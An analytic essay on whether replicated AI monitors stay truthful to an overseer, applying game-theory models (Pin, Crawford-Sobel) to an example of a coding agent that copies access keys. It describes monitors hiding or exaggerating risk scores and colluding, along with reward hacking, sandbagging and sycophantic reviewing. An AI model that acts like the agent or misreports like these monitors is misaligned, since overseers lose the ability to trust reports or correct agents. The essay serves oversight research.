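# Do AI monitors that see identical inputs keep each other's reports truthful?

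## The argument that identical monitors keep each other honest

An AI monitor is an AI model that examines material, such as a log of another AI system's work, a piece of code or a scientific paper, and reports on it to an overseer. The overseer is the person, institution or system that acts on the report, usually without having examined the material. Some overseers now give the same material to several monitors and compare or average their answers, which guards against accidental errors by one monitor. It may not guard against monitors that misreport on purpose, although a recent theorem about communication in networks can seem to show that it does.

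Suppose a company leaves an AI coding agent (a model that runs commands on a computer by itself) to repair a failing test suite overnight. Partway through, the agent opens a file of access keys that the repair does not obviously require. Three monitors, A, B and C, receive the same instructions and the same transcript of every message, command and result. They may be copies of one model or three different models, which does not matter for now. Each reports a risk score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as dangerous as such conduct gets). The overseer has not read the transcript and uses only the three scores to decide how tightly to restrict the agent, from 0 (let it carry on) to 1 (shut it down).

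### Several reviewers in practice

Organisations already do something close to this. AI companies use monitors to review transcripts of their internal agents, and people then examine whatever the monitors flag, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. They use monitors mostly because of the volume of transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, according to Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the evidence. It warned that it had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable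 AI agents", and that its method was not robust to those agents being deceptive.

The nearest real counterpart of A, B and C is a system that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, uses to measure how often models cheat on its tests. Hamin and Edelman's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), published by CAISI, describes the design. Three different models receive the same template, which contains a list of known ways to cheat on the test, the transcript, and background such as the intended solution. Each model returns a confidence from 1 to 10 for any cheating it finds, with a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI then combines the scores, and it reported the cases where the average reached 5. Hamin and Edelman estimated that successful solutions due to cheating made up at least 4.8%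 of logs on one internal security benchmark and well under 1% on two others, rates so low that spot checks by hand easily miss the cheating.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives three reasons for using several reviewer models, in this case three, instead of one. Several reviewers yield a more graded confidence, they reduce the effect of a single model's occasional false alarm or miss, and their disagreements showed the staff which rules were unclear. These reasons all concern error, not reviewers with a motive to mislead.

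A second example comes from scientific reviewing. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference where AI systems were both the main authors and the reviewers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the same 253 papers from 1 to 6, using the same prompt and instructions. The 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went on to a human expert.

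Some teams of AI reviewers don't fit this pattern. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of agents that examines nearly every code change at the company, while people decide whether to approve it. Anthropic tells its customers that the agents read the same code but each looks for a different class of issue. Because their tasks differ, a disagreement between them means much less than one between A and B.

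### The terms, on the example

A few terms from game theory make it possible to say exactly when a monitor has a reason to lie.

The *state*, θ, is the fact that the monitors report on and the overseer does not know. Here θ is how dangerous the agent's conduct was, on the same scale from 0 to 1. Suppose θ = 0.8, because the agent copied the keys to a place where it could use them later. A *signal* is what a monitor privately observes about the state, possibly with error. If A reads the transcript, mistakes one command for routine maintenance, and judges the risk to be 0.7, then A's signal is 0.7. All three monitors see the same transcript, but A's interpretation of it is private. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose from here on that all three signals are 0.8.

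The scores are *cheap talk*, meaning messages that take no effort to send, bind nobody, and can't be verified by the receiver. A can enter 0.2 as easily as 0.8, and an overseer who hasn't opened the transcript can't tell which is A's actual estimate. Real systems depart from this a little. CAISI's reviewers return message numbers, so a person can look up the passage behind an accusation. But a low score has no passage to cite, so a monitor can still hide a problem by entering one.

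*Bias*, written b, is the difference between the action a monitor wants the overseer to take and the action that is best for the overseer. Suppose the best restriction, θ, is 0.8. A monitor that wants the agent to keep running, and so prefers a restriction 0.3 lower than the best one, has b = −0.3 and wants 0.5. It may still have read the transcript perfectly. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, in which a harsh marker is also "biased". Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models score 2,904 coding-agent transcripts for severity from 1 to 10, and some models judged systematically more severely than others although all had rubrics to follow. This difference in scoring does not by itself show that the models want different outcomes.

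An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs from which no single agent gains by departing alone, and a *unilateral deviation* is such a departure: one agent changes its strategy while all the others keep theirs. Suppose the overseer sets the restriction at the average of the three scores. If everyone reports truthfully, the average is 0.8. Now A alone switches to 0.2, and the average falls to

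(0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6.

With b = 0, the change leaves A worse off, because 0.6 is further from its target of 0.8. With b = −0.3, A gains, because 0.6 is nearer to its target of 0.5. So truthful reporting can survive the unilateral deviation test when the monitors share the overseer's goal, but it fails here when A does not. The test considers only one agent at a time, so an equilibrium does not protect against A, B and C all switching to 0.2 together.

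Arrangements other than truthful reporting can also be stable. In a *babbling equilibrium*, the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. For example, all three monitors might report 0.5 whatever the transcript contains, while the overseer relies on a prior opinion of the agent. No monitor gains by starting to tell the truth, because the overseer ignores the scores, and the overseer gains nothing by using scores that are always 0.5.

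### The argument in five premises

With these terms, the case for trusting A, B and C runs as follows.

1. Monitors with identical inputs have the same evidence.
2. Agents with the same evidence and the same goals gain nothing by misreporting to each other.
3. The monitors do share their goals.
4. Monitors that are truthful to each other are truthful to the overseer.
5. Truthful reports that agree are correct.

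If all five hold, an overseer who receives three scores of 0.8 can act on that score without opening the transcript. This is attractive because the overseer needs only the money to run a few more monitors, not a way to check reports or penalize false ones.

Premise 2 is the only one backed by a proof. In *Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs*, Pin (2026) studies agents who receive private signals, send each other messages and then act. He shows that truthful reporting is an equilibrium in a clique, a group in which every member is linked to every other. His examples are researchers, firms and traders, and the model contains no AI. Pin also proves that a babbling equilibrium exists in every network he considers, including cliques, so premise 2 is best read as the claim that truthfulness is stable once the agents are truthful, which doesn't guarantee that they will be. The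 other four premises are not part of the theorem. They are added to apply it to AI monitors, and each needs its own support.

Premise 1, that identical inputs amount to the same evidence, is less obvious than it sounds. Pin's agents begin with different signals and come to hold the same evidence by exchanging them, whereas A, B and C begin with the same file and may exchange nothing. Bianchi and colleagues report that at Agents4Science, given identical papers and an identical prompt, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of reviewers. Agents who had the same evidence in Pin's sense, and who all wanted accuracy, would have given the same answer. The spread could come from different readings of the papers, different uses of the scale (as in the severity gaps that Apollo Research measured)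 or different aims, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Copies of one model would presumably give closer scores.

Premise 3, that the monitors share their goals, is true in Pin's model because he wrote payoffs under which every agent wants to be right about the state and to act in line with its neighbours. An AI monitor's goals, if it has any, come from its training rather than from payoffs someone wrote down. "Share" is also ambiguous, because monitors may share goals with each other but not with the overseer. Three monitors that all have b = −0.3 may agree perfectly about what should happen to the agent, which would satisfy premise 3 but not help the overseer.

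### Truthful to whom, and correct about what

The argument gets from premise 2 to its conclusion through three claims that are easy to confuse: that the monitors are truthful to each other, that they are truthful to the overseer, and that their reports are accurate, meaning close to θ. Any of these can hold while another fails, as three versions of the example show.

| Case | True risk θ | What the monitors find | What they tell each other | What they tell the overseer |
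|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did little harm, and all three see that | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The agent was dangerous, and all three miss it | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The agent was dangerous, and all three hide it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In every row, the monitors are truthful to each other and the overseer receives the same three numbers, but the overseer would be right to act on those numbers only in the top row.

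Hiding the danger breaks premise 4, the step from honesty among monitors to honesty towards the overseer. Pin's theorem does not cover that step, because his model has no overseer. Everyone who receives a message in his model also has their own signal and belongs to the group whose incentives he analyses. The overseer of A, B and C has no signal and is outside the group. Neither CAISI nor Agents4Science describes any exchange between its reviewers before they report, so premise 2 may have nothing to apply to in those systems, and the argument would depend entirely on the message to the overseer.

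Premise 5 fails if the monitors miss the danger, which even honest monitors can do. Hall and Thompson tested several models on transcripts that people had labelled. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best monitors caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a benchmark task) but only around 80% of sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do). Extra monitors would help with the remaining fifth if they missed different cases, but models tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, found that the scoring errors of AI paper reviewers were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

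A report can be accurate without being truthful. If the true risk is 0.8, and a monitor estimates it at 0.2 but reports 0.8 to get the agent shut down for some other reason, the overseer receives the right number by accident.

Honest misreading and deliberate concealment need different remedies. A more capable model or a better rubric should reduce honest misreadings, but neither gives a monitor that has understood the transcript a reason to report what it found, and a more capable monitor may be better at concealment. The two failures can also look the same from outside. Gemini 2.5 Pro called one Agents4Science submission "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable ones. Bianchi and colleagues class the model's review as sycophancy. A high score could mean that the model misjudged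 the paper or that its praise did not reflect its assessment.

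## Why shared evidence removes the reason to misreport, and when it stops doing so

Premise 2, that agents with the same evidence and goals gain nothing by misreporting to each other, rests on Pin's theorem. However, A, B and C only partly meet some of the theorem's conditions.

### Pin's model

Pin considers a group of agents who want to estimate an unknown number, the state θ. Before anyone has evidence, θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and precision σ (one divided by the variance, so high precision means little uncertainty). Three things then happen.

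1. Each agent i privately observes a signal xᵢ, which equals θ plus a normally distributed error of precision τᵢ. The errors are independent of each other. Everyone knows how precise the other signals are, but not what they were.
2. Each agent sends a private message, which is just a number, to each of its neighbours in the network. It can send different numbers to different neighbours, and nobody can check them.
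3. Each agent chooses an action aᵢ, which can be any number.

Agent i's payoff is

−(aᵢ − θ)² − γ × (the average of (aᵢ − aⱼ)² over i's neighbours j).

The first term is the loss from being wrong about the state. The second is the loss from acting differently from one's neighbours, weighted by a positive γ. Pin also lets agents choose their links beforehand, at a cost, but the theorem takes the links as given.

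No agent in this model has a bias, since each would ideally act at exactly θ. But agent i gets nothing for helping a neighbour to be right, and cares about aⱼ only because i wants its own action to be close to it. So a sender might want to shift a neighbour's action, and the theorem has to rule that out.

### Why a lie only adds loss in a clique

Take a clique C and suppose that everyone in it reports truthfully. Each member then holds the same list of signals, and Bayes' rule gives each of them the same estimate of θ:

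μ = (the sum of τₖxₖ over all members k) / (σ + S),

where S is the total precision of the members' signals. Precise signals count for more, and the σ in the denominator pulls the estimate towards the prior mean of 0. Every member chooses the action μ. The coordination loss is then zero, and the expected squared error is 1/(σ + S), the lowest that anyone can reach with these signals.

Now let agent i tell neighbour j that its signal was m instead of xᵢ. Normal errors can take any size, so no message is impossible and j has no way to spot the lie. Agent j puts m into the formula and acts at μ + δⱼ, where

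δⱼ = τᵢ(m − xᵢ) / (σ + S).

Agent i still knows the true μ, because the others told it the truth, and it remembers its own lie. It can therefore adjust its action to μ + t for any t it likes. Its expected loss, beyond the unavoidable 1/(σ + S), is

t² + γ × (the average of (t − δⱼ)² over i's neighbours j).

With truthful messages, every δⱼ is zero, and choosing t = 0 makes the expression zero. If i has lied to even one neighbour, the expression can't reach zero, because the first term is zero only when t = 0 and the term for that neighbour is zero only when t = δⱼ, which is nonzero. Any lie therefore leaves i strictly worse off, whatever it does afterwards, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

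For example, let σ, γ and all the precisions be 1, and let three agents have signals of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The shared estimate is 2.4/4 = 0.6. If agent 1 tells agent 2 that its signal was 2.0, and tells agent 3 the truth, agent 2 acts at 0.8 instead of 0.6. Agent 1's best response is then to move its own action to 0.65, which leaves it with an extra loss of 0.015. Agent 1 bears this loss even though nobody has caught the lie, and only because it wanted agent 2 to act on the right number.

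Several agents couldn't gain by lying together either, because truthful reporting already gives each of them the smallest error possible within their network and no coordination loss. This holds only if there is no bias.

The babbling equilibrium, in which everyone ignores the messages, also exists in cliques and is bad for everyone. With three agents and all parameters set to 1, each agent's expected loss is 7/9, or about 0.78, compared with 0.25 under truthful reporting.

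### How truth can fail when nobody has a bias

Pin shows with a small example what can happen outside a clique. Three agents stand in a line, so that agent 2 has links to agents 1 and 3, but those two have no link to each other. All the parameters are again 1. Suppose that everyone is truthful. Agent 2 then knows all three signals, while agents 1 and 3 each know only two. Solving for the best actions gives

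a₁ = (3/10)x₁ + (7/20)x₂,

a₂ = (1/5)x₁ + (3/10)x₂ + (1/5)x₃,

and a₃ mirrors a₁.

Consider agent 1 at the moment when it knows only x₁ and has to choose a message m to agent 2. It expects θ to be x₁/2, and it also expects x₂ and x₃ to be x₁/2 each. It therefore expects agent 2 to act at m/5 + x₁/4. Agent 1 gives equal weight to being right and to matching agent 2, so it will later act halfway between its estimate of θ and its estimate of a₂. If those two estimates are a distance g apart, the gap costs it (g/2)² twice over, or g²/2. Its expected loss is therefore

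½(x₁/4 − m/5)² + 0.3875,

where the constant collects the uncertainty that no message can change. The loss is smallest when m = (5/4)x₁. With a truthful message the gap is x₁/20 and the loss is x₁²/800 higher. So agent 1 gains x₁²/800 by exaggerating, and truthful reporting is not an equilibrium.

Agent 1 exaggerates because agent 2 gives its signal less weight than agent 1 wants. The best estimate of θ from all three signals is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/4, which gives x₁ a weight of 1/4. Agent 2 knows all three signals but gives x₁ a weight of only 1/5, because it also wants to stay close to agent 3, who never hears x₁ and can't respond to it. Agent 1 has no link to agent 3 and no reason to accommodate it, so it restores the weight of 1/4 by multiplying its signal by 5/4. If agent 2 expected this and scaled the message back down, agent 1 would exaggerate further. No equilibrium on this line lets every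 signal through exactly.

The incentive to misreport is small in this example. If x₁ = 2, misreporting reduces agent 1's expected loss of about 0.39 by only 0.005. Starting from the truthful message, a slight exaggeration gains agent 1 |x₁|/100 per unit, so a penalty of 0.02 per unit of misstatement would keep it honest for every signal between −2 and 2. The incentive may be larger or smaller for real monitors, but the example shows that agents without any bias can have a reason to misreport.

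### Unequal evidence is not enough by itself

It would be easy to conclude that truthfulness fails whenever agents hold different evidence. Two earlier models show that this is too strong.

*Strategic Communication Networks* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2009) also studies agents who want to be right about a state and close to each other. The state is the sum of everyone's independent private signals, and each agent decides whom to inform. Unlike in Pin's line, every agent wants to match every other agent, including those it doesn't talk to. If all biases are equal, no agent has an incentive to misreport, whichever agents end up uninformed.

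The difference in the signals does not explain this, as a short calculation with Pin's own signals confirms. Keep the line and all the parameters, but let each agent want to match both of the others. Write e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the three actions as agent 1 expects them when it knows only x₁ and intends to report it truthfully. The best replies give

e₁ = x₁/4 + (e₂ + e₃)/4 and e₂ = x₁/4 + (e₁ + e₃)/4.

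Subtracting one from the other leaves e₁ = e₂. Agent 1 now expects agent 2 to choose the same action as agent 1, so it has no reason to try to change agent 2's action. Agent 3 is as ignorant of x₁ as before, but agents 1 and 2 now make the same allowance for that ignorance.

Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani (2013), in *Strategic information transmission networks*, drop the wish to match altogether. Each agent in their model wants everybody's action, not only its own, to be close to what it considers ideal. In private communication, agent i can be truthful to agent j if their biases differ by at most 1/(2(kⱼ + 3)), where kⱼ is the number of agents who report truthfully to j. With equal biases the difference is zero, so the condition holds in any network. (When biases do differ, a better-informed receiver makes truth harder to sustain, because a lie then moves that receiver only a little and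 is less likely to overshoot.)

The network matters again in the third comparison. *Who Says What* (Bhowmik, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) models the state as the sum of private signals between 0 and 1, and agents want to match only their neighbours, as in Pin's model. In a complete network, where everyone sees every message, agents with equal biases can report their signals in as much detail as they like. In a three-member star, however, the centre hears both outer agents, but they don't hear each other. When the centre's belief about an outer agent's signal changes, the centre moves its action by only 3/5 as much, although the state moves one for one with the signal. An outer agent with signal s therefore wants the centre to believe (5/3)s − 1/3. If its signal is 0.8, it wants the centre to believe 1.0, and if its signal is 0.2, it wants the centre to believe 0. It wants the centre to know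 the truth only if its signal is exactly 0.5.

An outer agent can then convey at most which interval its signal falls in. With three intervals and equal biases, solving Bhowmik and colleagues' condition for the boundaries puts them at about 0.41 and 0.59. More intervals barely help, because the new ones cluster near 0.5. However many there are, all signals above about 0.61 share one message, and all signals below about 0.39 share another.

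| Model and network | Whom each agent wants to match | Does everyone get the same signals? | Can reports be exact if nobody has a different bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin, clique | All members | Yes | Yes |
| Pin, line of three | Neighbours only | No | No |
| Hagenbach and Koessler, any network | Everyone | Not always | Yes |
| Galeotti and colleagues, any network | Nobody | Not always | Yes |
| Bhowmik and colleagues, complete network | Everyone | Yes | Yes, to any level of detail |
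| Bhowmik and colleagues, star of three | Neighbours only | No | No |

In these models, agents with equal biases have a reason to misreport only if they hold unequal evidence and want to match different people. The same combination could arise among monitors. For example, monitor B might write the final verdict on a transcript and have to keep it consistent with an earlier verdict by monitor C, who never saw monitor A's findings. B will tend to underweight those findings, so A, who only wants the verdict to be right, has a reason to overstate them. A clique avoids this because its members hold equal evidence.

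### Monitors with one input have nothing to tell each other

In Pin's theorem, the incentive to tell the truth comes from pooling different signals, and monitors that start with the same evidence have no different signals to pool. They still seem to satisfy the theorem if premise 1 is right and identical inputs amount to the same evidence, because they already have the shared evidence that his agents reach only at the end.

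The following is an inference from Pin's model, not a result that Pin states. If the only change to the model is that all members of the clique observe the same signal x, with precision τ, then each member's best estimate is τx/(σ + τ) before any messages are sent. If A now sends B some number m, B learns nothing, because B has already seen everything that A has seen. B's action doesn't change, so δ is zero and A's loss is the same for every m, true or false.

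Each monitor is therefore indifferent between truth and falsehood. Truthful reporting is still an equilibrium, but only in the weak sense that no monitor gains by deviating, and the same is true of any other pattern of messages. If A, B and C have all read the risk as 0.8, they could tell each other 0.8, 0.2 or anything else, and none would gain by changing its message. Pin's result mattered because lying carried a strict penalty, which is absent here. Hagenbach and Koessler mention a related case in which a second agent knows almost exactly what the sender knows. If the receivers already hear from that agent, the sender's message has little effect on what they do.

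The indifference is exact only if the monitors read the input in the same way. If A, B and C see the same transcript but judge it slightly differently, each has a private signal, and Pin's proof applies again provided that they exchange their readings. The proof doesn't require their errors to be independent, because it uses only the fact that everyone holds the same list of signals after the exchange. A false reading would move the others away from the best shared estimate, which would leave the liar worse off.

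But the other monitors have to use the reports they receive, and they gain less from doing so when their readings are closer together. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and each of three monitors reads θ with an independent error of variance 1. Pooling their readings then cuts the expected squared error from 0.5 to 0.25. With an error variance of 0.01, pooling cuts it only from 0.0099 to 0.0033, so a monitor that ignored the other reports would lose little accuracy. The theorem's protection is therefore most useful when monitors see different inputs and communicate, but the proposal to trust replicated monitors usually gives them the same input and no communication.

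### The same input can still leave evidence unequal

In Pin's model, an agent's evidence consists of its signals, and all agents interpret a signal the same way. A monitor's evidence also includes the rest of its prompt, whatever its tools return, and what it learned in training. Two monitors can receive the same transcript but differ in all three.

The context an AI judge sees can change its ratings. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had AI judges rate the same answers twice on a scale from 1 to 5, once alone and once with the views of six invented people who had discussed the question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini shifted the opposite way, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly moved.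 So if one monitor sees a discussion that another doesn't, their scores for the same material can differ, and the direction depends on the model.

Giving judges the correct answer matters more. Guerra and colleagues also had the four smaller, open-weight judges rate answers that were known to be right or wrong. Without the correct answer in the prompt, the judges rated right answers 3.91 on average and wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. With it, the gap grew to 3.30 points. Two judges reading the same answer can therefore differ greatly in how well they can assess it if only one has been given the correct answer.

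Extra material doesn't always help, though. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) asked six AI judges to score sequences of tool calls by AI agents, with and without a correct reference sequence, and compared their scores with those of a rule-based program. Seeing the reference lowered agreement with the program by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro, possibly because these judges stuck too closely to the reference. Even when all six judges had the reference, they agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.42 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Monitors given the same extra context therefore won't necessarily get the same information from it.

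Tools can make monitors' evidence differ further, because each monitor may find different things. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) compares 15 models on political claims. In some conditions, the models relied on what they already knew, plus whatever they found if they had web search. In another, they all also received summaries of relevant articles that the researchers had retrieved. The paper reports that the models weren't reliable without these summaries, even when they could reason at length and search. Two monitors that check the same claim by searching may read different pages, and their verdicts alone don't show which ones.

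Background knowledge is harder to equalize than context or tools because an overseer can't just add it to a prompt or take it out. Some monitors may also fail to use new context that conflicts with their training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which common safety judges missed many unsafe responses when they had to take a user's profile into account, although some judges adapted to a simple change in the definition of safety. If A can use a note saying that the agent had permission to open the keys and B can't, they effectively have different evidence, even though the note is in both prompts.

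These differences can spread the scores and also give a monitor a reason to mislead. In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009), an adviser and a decision maker share the same preferences but start with different opinions about the facts. According to Che and Kartik's summary for Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, the two will draw different conclusions from the adviser's signal unless it settles the matter completely, and the adviser will typically withhold some of what it knows.

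Pin's updating rule shows how large the effect can be when the adviser can report any number. Suppose the adviser's prior estimate of θ is 0, the decision maker's is 1, and both priors and the signal have precision 1. The signal is 0.6, so the adviser estimates that θ is 0.3. If it reports 0.6 truthfully, the decision maker will settle on 0.8, which the adviser considers far too high. To bring the decision maker to 0.3, the adviser would have to report −0.4. It would want to do this even though it has no bias in the sense used here, because both of them want the action to equal θ. If the signal had precision 9, the adviser would want to report about 0.49, a much smaller lie. So differences in background matter most when the transcript is ambiguous, which is also when an overseer most needs advice.

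Talking can remove this problem only if the monitors can convey the reasons behind their opinions. In Pin's model, a single number conveys everything an agent knows, but a monitor's risk score between 0 and 1 doesn't show, for example, that a particular deployment tool routinely opens key files. A written justification might convey this, if the receiving monitor takes it into account.

### An overseer can belong to the clique

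The overseer's lack of a signal does not by itself exclude her from the theorem, because Pin's agents also don't know each other's signals until they talk.

Suppose that monitors A, B and C each have their own reading of the transcript and report it to each other and to the overseer, and that all four have Pin's payoffs. This slightly extends Pin's model, which gives every agent a signal of some precision, because the overseer's signal has precision zero. The proof still works for the three monitors. After truthful reports, the overseer has the same three readings as the monitors and chooses the same action. If A understates its reading to her by 0.6, with all the other parameters at 1, her action falls by 0.15. A's payoff then falls slightly, by about 0.006, because it rewards A for acting correctly and in line with her.

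Most real systems have fewer links. CAISI's three reviewer models apparently report only to a central point, which makes the network a star. Bhowmik and colleagues find that the outer agents in a star exaggerate when the centre tries to match other agents' actions as well as to be right. This doesn't automatically carry over to reviewers, who take no action apart from reporting. If each reviewer wants only the overseer's decision to be as close to θ as possible, and the overseer uses the reports to form her best estimate, a lie moves her decision away from that estimate, so telling the truth is again strictly best. If she also has to keep her decision in line with someone who hasn't seen the reports, the reviewers have a reason to exaggerate.

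B ignores a false number from A because B has already seen the transcript. The overseer hasn't, so A's number can change what she does. If A's goal is for her to choose the right restriction, it now has a reason to report the right number, which it didn't have with B. But a monitor whose goal is a looser restriction could have the same links and the same reading of the transcript, and it would gain by giving her a lower number.

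## Monitors whose goals differ from the overseer's

An overseer who suspects that a monitor is biased toward a looser restriction than she prefers can allow for that bias when she reads its scores. How much she can still learn from them depends on how large the bias is. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed this for one informed sender and one receiver in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Their result is the natural starting point for testing premise 3 (the monitors share their goals) and premise 4 (monitors that are truthful to each other are truthful to the overseer).

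### What one biased monitor can convey

In this example, a single monitor knows θ exactly, and the overseer considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She chooses a restriction a and loses (a − θ)². The monitor loses (a − θ − b)², so it prefers that she choose θ + b. Both of them know b. In the first case, b = 0.12, so the monitor is strict and always prefers a slightly tighter restriction than is best for the overseer.

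Truthful reporting isn't an equilibrium here. If the overseer believes every score, a monitor that sees 0.50 will report 0.62, and she will choose 0.62, which is the value it prefers. If she subtracts 0.12 to correct for this, it will report 0.74, and she will again choose 0.62. No equilibrium can reveal θ to her exactly, because some message would lead her to choose 0.62, and a monitor that saw 0.50 would send it.

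Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which interval the state θ lies in. To see why, suppose two messages lead the overseer to choose different restrictions. The monitor is indifferent between them at some cutoff value of θ, where θ + b is exactly midway between the two restrictions. It sends the message that leads to the lower restriction when θ is below the cutoff, and the other message when θ is above it. The overseer chooses the average θ behind each message, so her lower restriction can't be above the cutoff and her higher one can't be below it. Since the cutoff is b below the midpoint, the lower restriction is at least b below the midpoint too, and the two restrictions are at least 2b apart. With b = 0.12, the gap is at least 0.24, so only a few different restrictions fit between 0 and 1.

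The same indifference fixes the lengths of the intervals, as Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, part of an MIT course. Let t be the boundary between an interval of length ℓ and the next one up, of length m. The overseer chooses the midpoint of whichever interval the monitor reports, which is t − ℓ/2 or t + m/2. A monitor at the boundary wants t + b, and this has to be midway between the two:

t + b = t + (m − ℓ)/4, so m = ℓ + 4b.

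Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, they fill the range from 0 to 1 when

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The first interval must have a positive length, which requires

N(N − 1) < 1/(2b).

The largest whole number that satisfies this is the maximum number of intervals. With b = 0.12 the right-hand side is 4.17, so two intervals are possible (2 × 1 = 2) but three are not (3 × 2 = 6). The first runs from 0 to 0.26 and the second from 0.26 to 1. The overseer learns only whether the risk is below or above 0.26, and she sets the restriction at 0.13 or 0.63. At the boundary, the monitor's preferred restriction is 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both of her options. If θ = 0.8, as in the running example, she chooses 0.63, the same restriction as for a transcript with a risk of 0.3.

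*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the most informative equilibrium for four biases. The last row below adds the case where the only equilibrium is babbling, in which reports carry no information.

| Bias b | Maximum number of intervals | Overseer's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 |
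| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 |

For a lenient monitor, by contrast, an alarm is more precise than a reassurance. With b = −0.12 the boundary is at 0.74, so an alarm places the risk in the top quarter of the scale and the overseer chooses 0.87. A reassurance places it anywhere below the boundary, and the overseer chooses 0.37. Monitor A's bias, b = −0.3, exceeds the limit of 0.25 in magnitude, so an overseer who knows that bias can learn nothing from A's score.

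The monitor loses from this too. With b = 0.12, its expected loss is 0.0496, but it would be 0.0144 if the overseer could learn the truth. The monitor would do better if it could commit to honesty in advance, but cheap talk doesn't allow that.

A biased monitor can still report truthfully if the possible facts are far enough apart. In Wolitzky's example θ can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and b = 3/16. A monitor that sees 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because this cuts its loss from (3/16)² to (1/16)². If b were 1/8 or less, the same lie would overshoot the monitor's preferred outcome by at least as much as the truth undershoots it, so the monitor would have no reason to lie. An overseer might therefore get a truthful answer to "did the agent copy the keys to another machine?" from a monitor whose risk scores she can't trust, if the answer changes the best restriction by at least twice the bias.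 Giving the monitor a coarser scale, such as whole numbers from 1 to 10, doesn't have this effect, because the underlying risk still varies continuously.

All of this assumes that the overseer acts on her best guess after reading the score. She could instead commit herself to setting the restriction equal to the score, whatever she suspects. The monitor would then get θ + 0.12 (or 1, where that is the limit), and her expected squared error would be about 0.013, well below the 0.035 in the table. Wolitzky notes that delegation of this kind makes more outcomes possible than cheap talk does. The rule is only as good as the monitor, though. With b = −0.3 the error rises to 0.072, not much better than the 0.083 she would get by ignoring the monitor, and beyond a bias of about 0.33 she would do better to ignore it. An overseer who feeds scores straight into an automatic rule is relying on the bias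 being small. (Her position might also be better than the equilibrium suggests, since Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that language models given a stated bias mostly announced the true state plus the bias, which a receiver who knows b can undo.)

### One biased member in a clique

No member of Pin's clique has a bias. Bhowmik and colleagues prove results for a complete network in which some members are biased and every message is public. The state θ is again the sum of the members' independent signals, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but member i now wants its action to be close to θ + bᵢ, where bᵢ is its bias, and, with equal weight, to each of the others' actions.

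Let Dᵢ be the sum of member i's bias differences from all the others, that is, of bᵢ − bⱼ over every other member j. With n members, the number of intervals R in which member i can report its signal has to satisfy

R(R − 1) < (n − 1)(n + 1) / (2n|Dᵢ|).

If Dᵢ = 0, there is no limit. The condition has the same form as Crawford and Sobel's, with Dᵢ replacing b. The differences add up because a public report shifts the actions of all the others by the same amount. The sender cares only whether those actions, taken together, are too high or too low for its goals.

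With three members, one with bias b and two with none, the right-hand side becomes 4/(3|Dᵢ|). The biased member differs from both of the others, so its |Dᵢ| is 2b. Each unbiased member differs only from the biased one, so its |Dᵢ| is b. For b = 0.1, the biased member's limit is 4/0.6, or about 6.67, which allows three intervals (3 × 2 = 6) but not four.

| Bias of the one biased member | Its maximum number of intervals | Maximum for each unbiased member |
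|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

(These counts follow the theorem. A remark after it uses the constant 6 at one point where the theorem gives 16/3, which would change some of them.)

Even a bias of 0.01 ends exact reporting, and a bias of 0.5 stops the biased member from conveying any information. At 0.1, the member's possible signals fall into three very uneven intervals, with boundaries at about 0.03 and 0.37, so nearly two thirds of them share one message. The unbiased members also report less precisely. The biased member receives their messages, and they want to pull its action back towards their own, so they have a reason to skew their reports against its bias.

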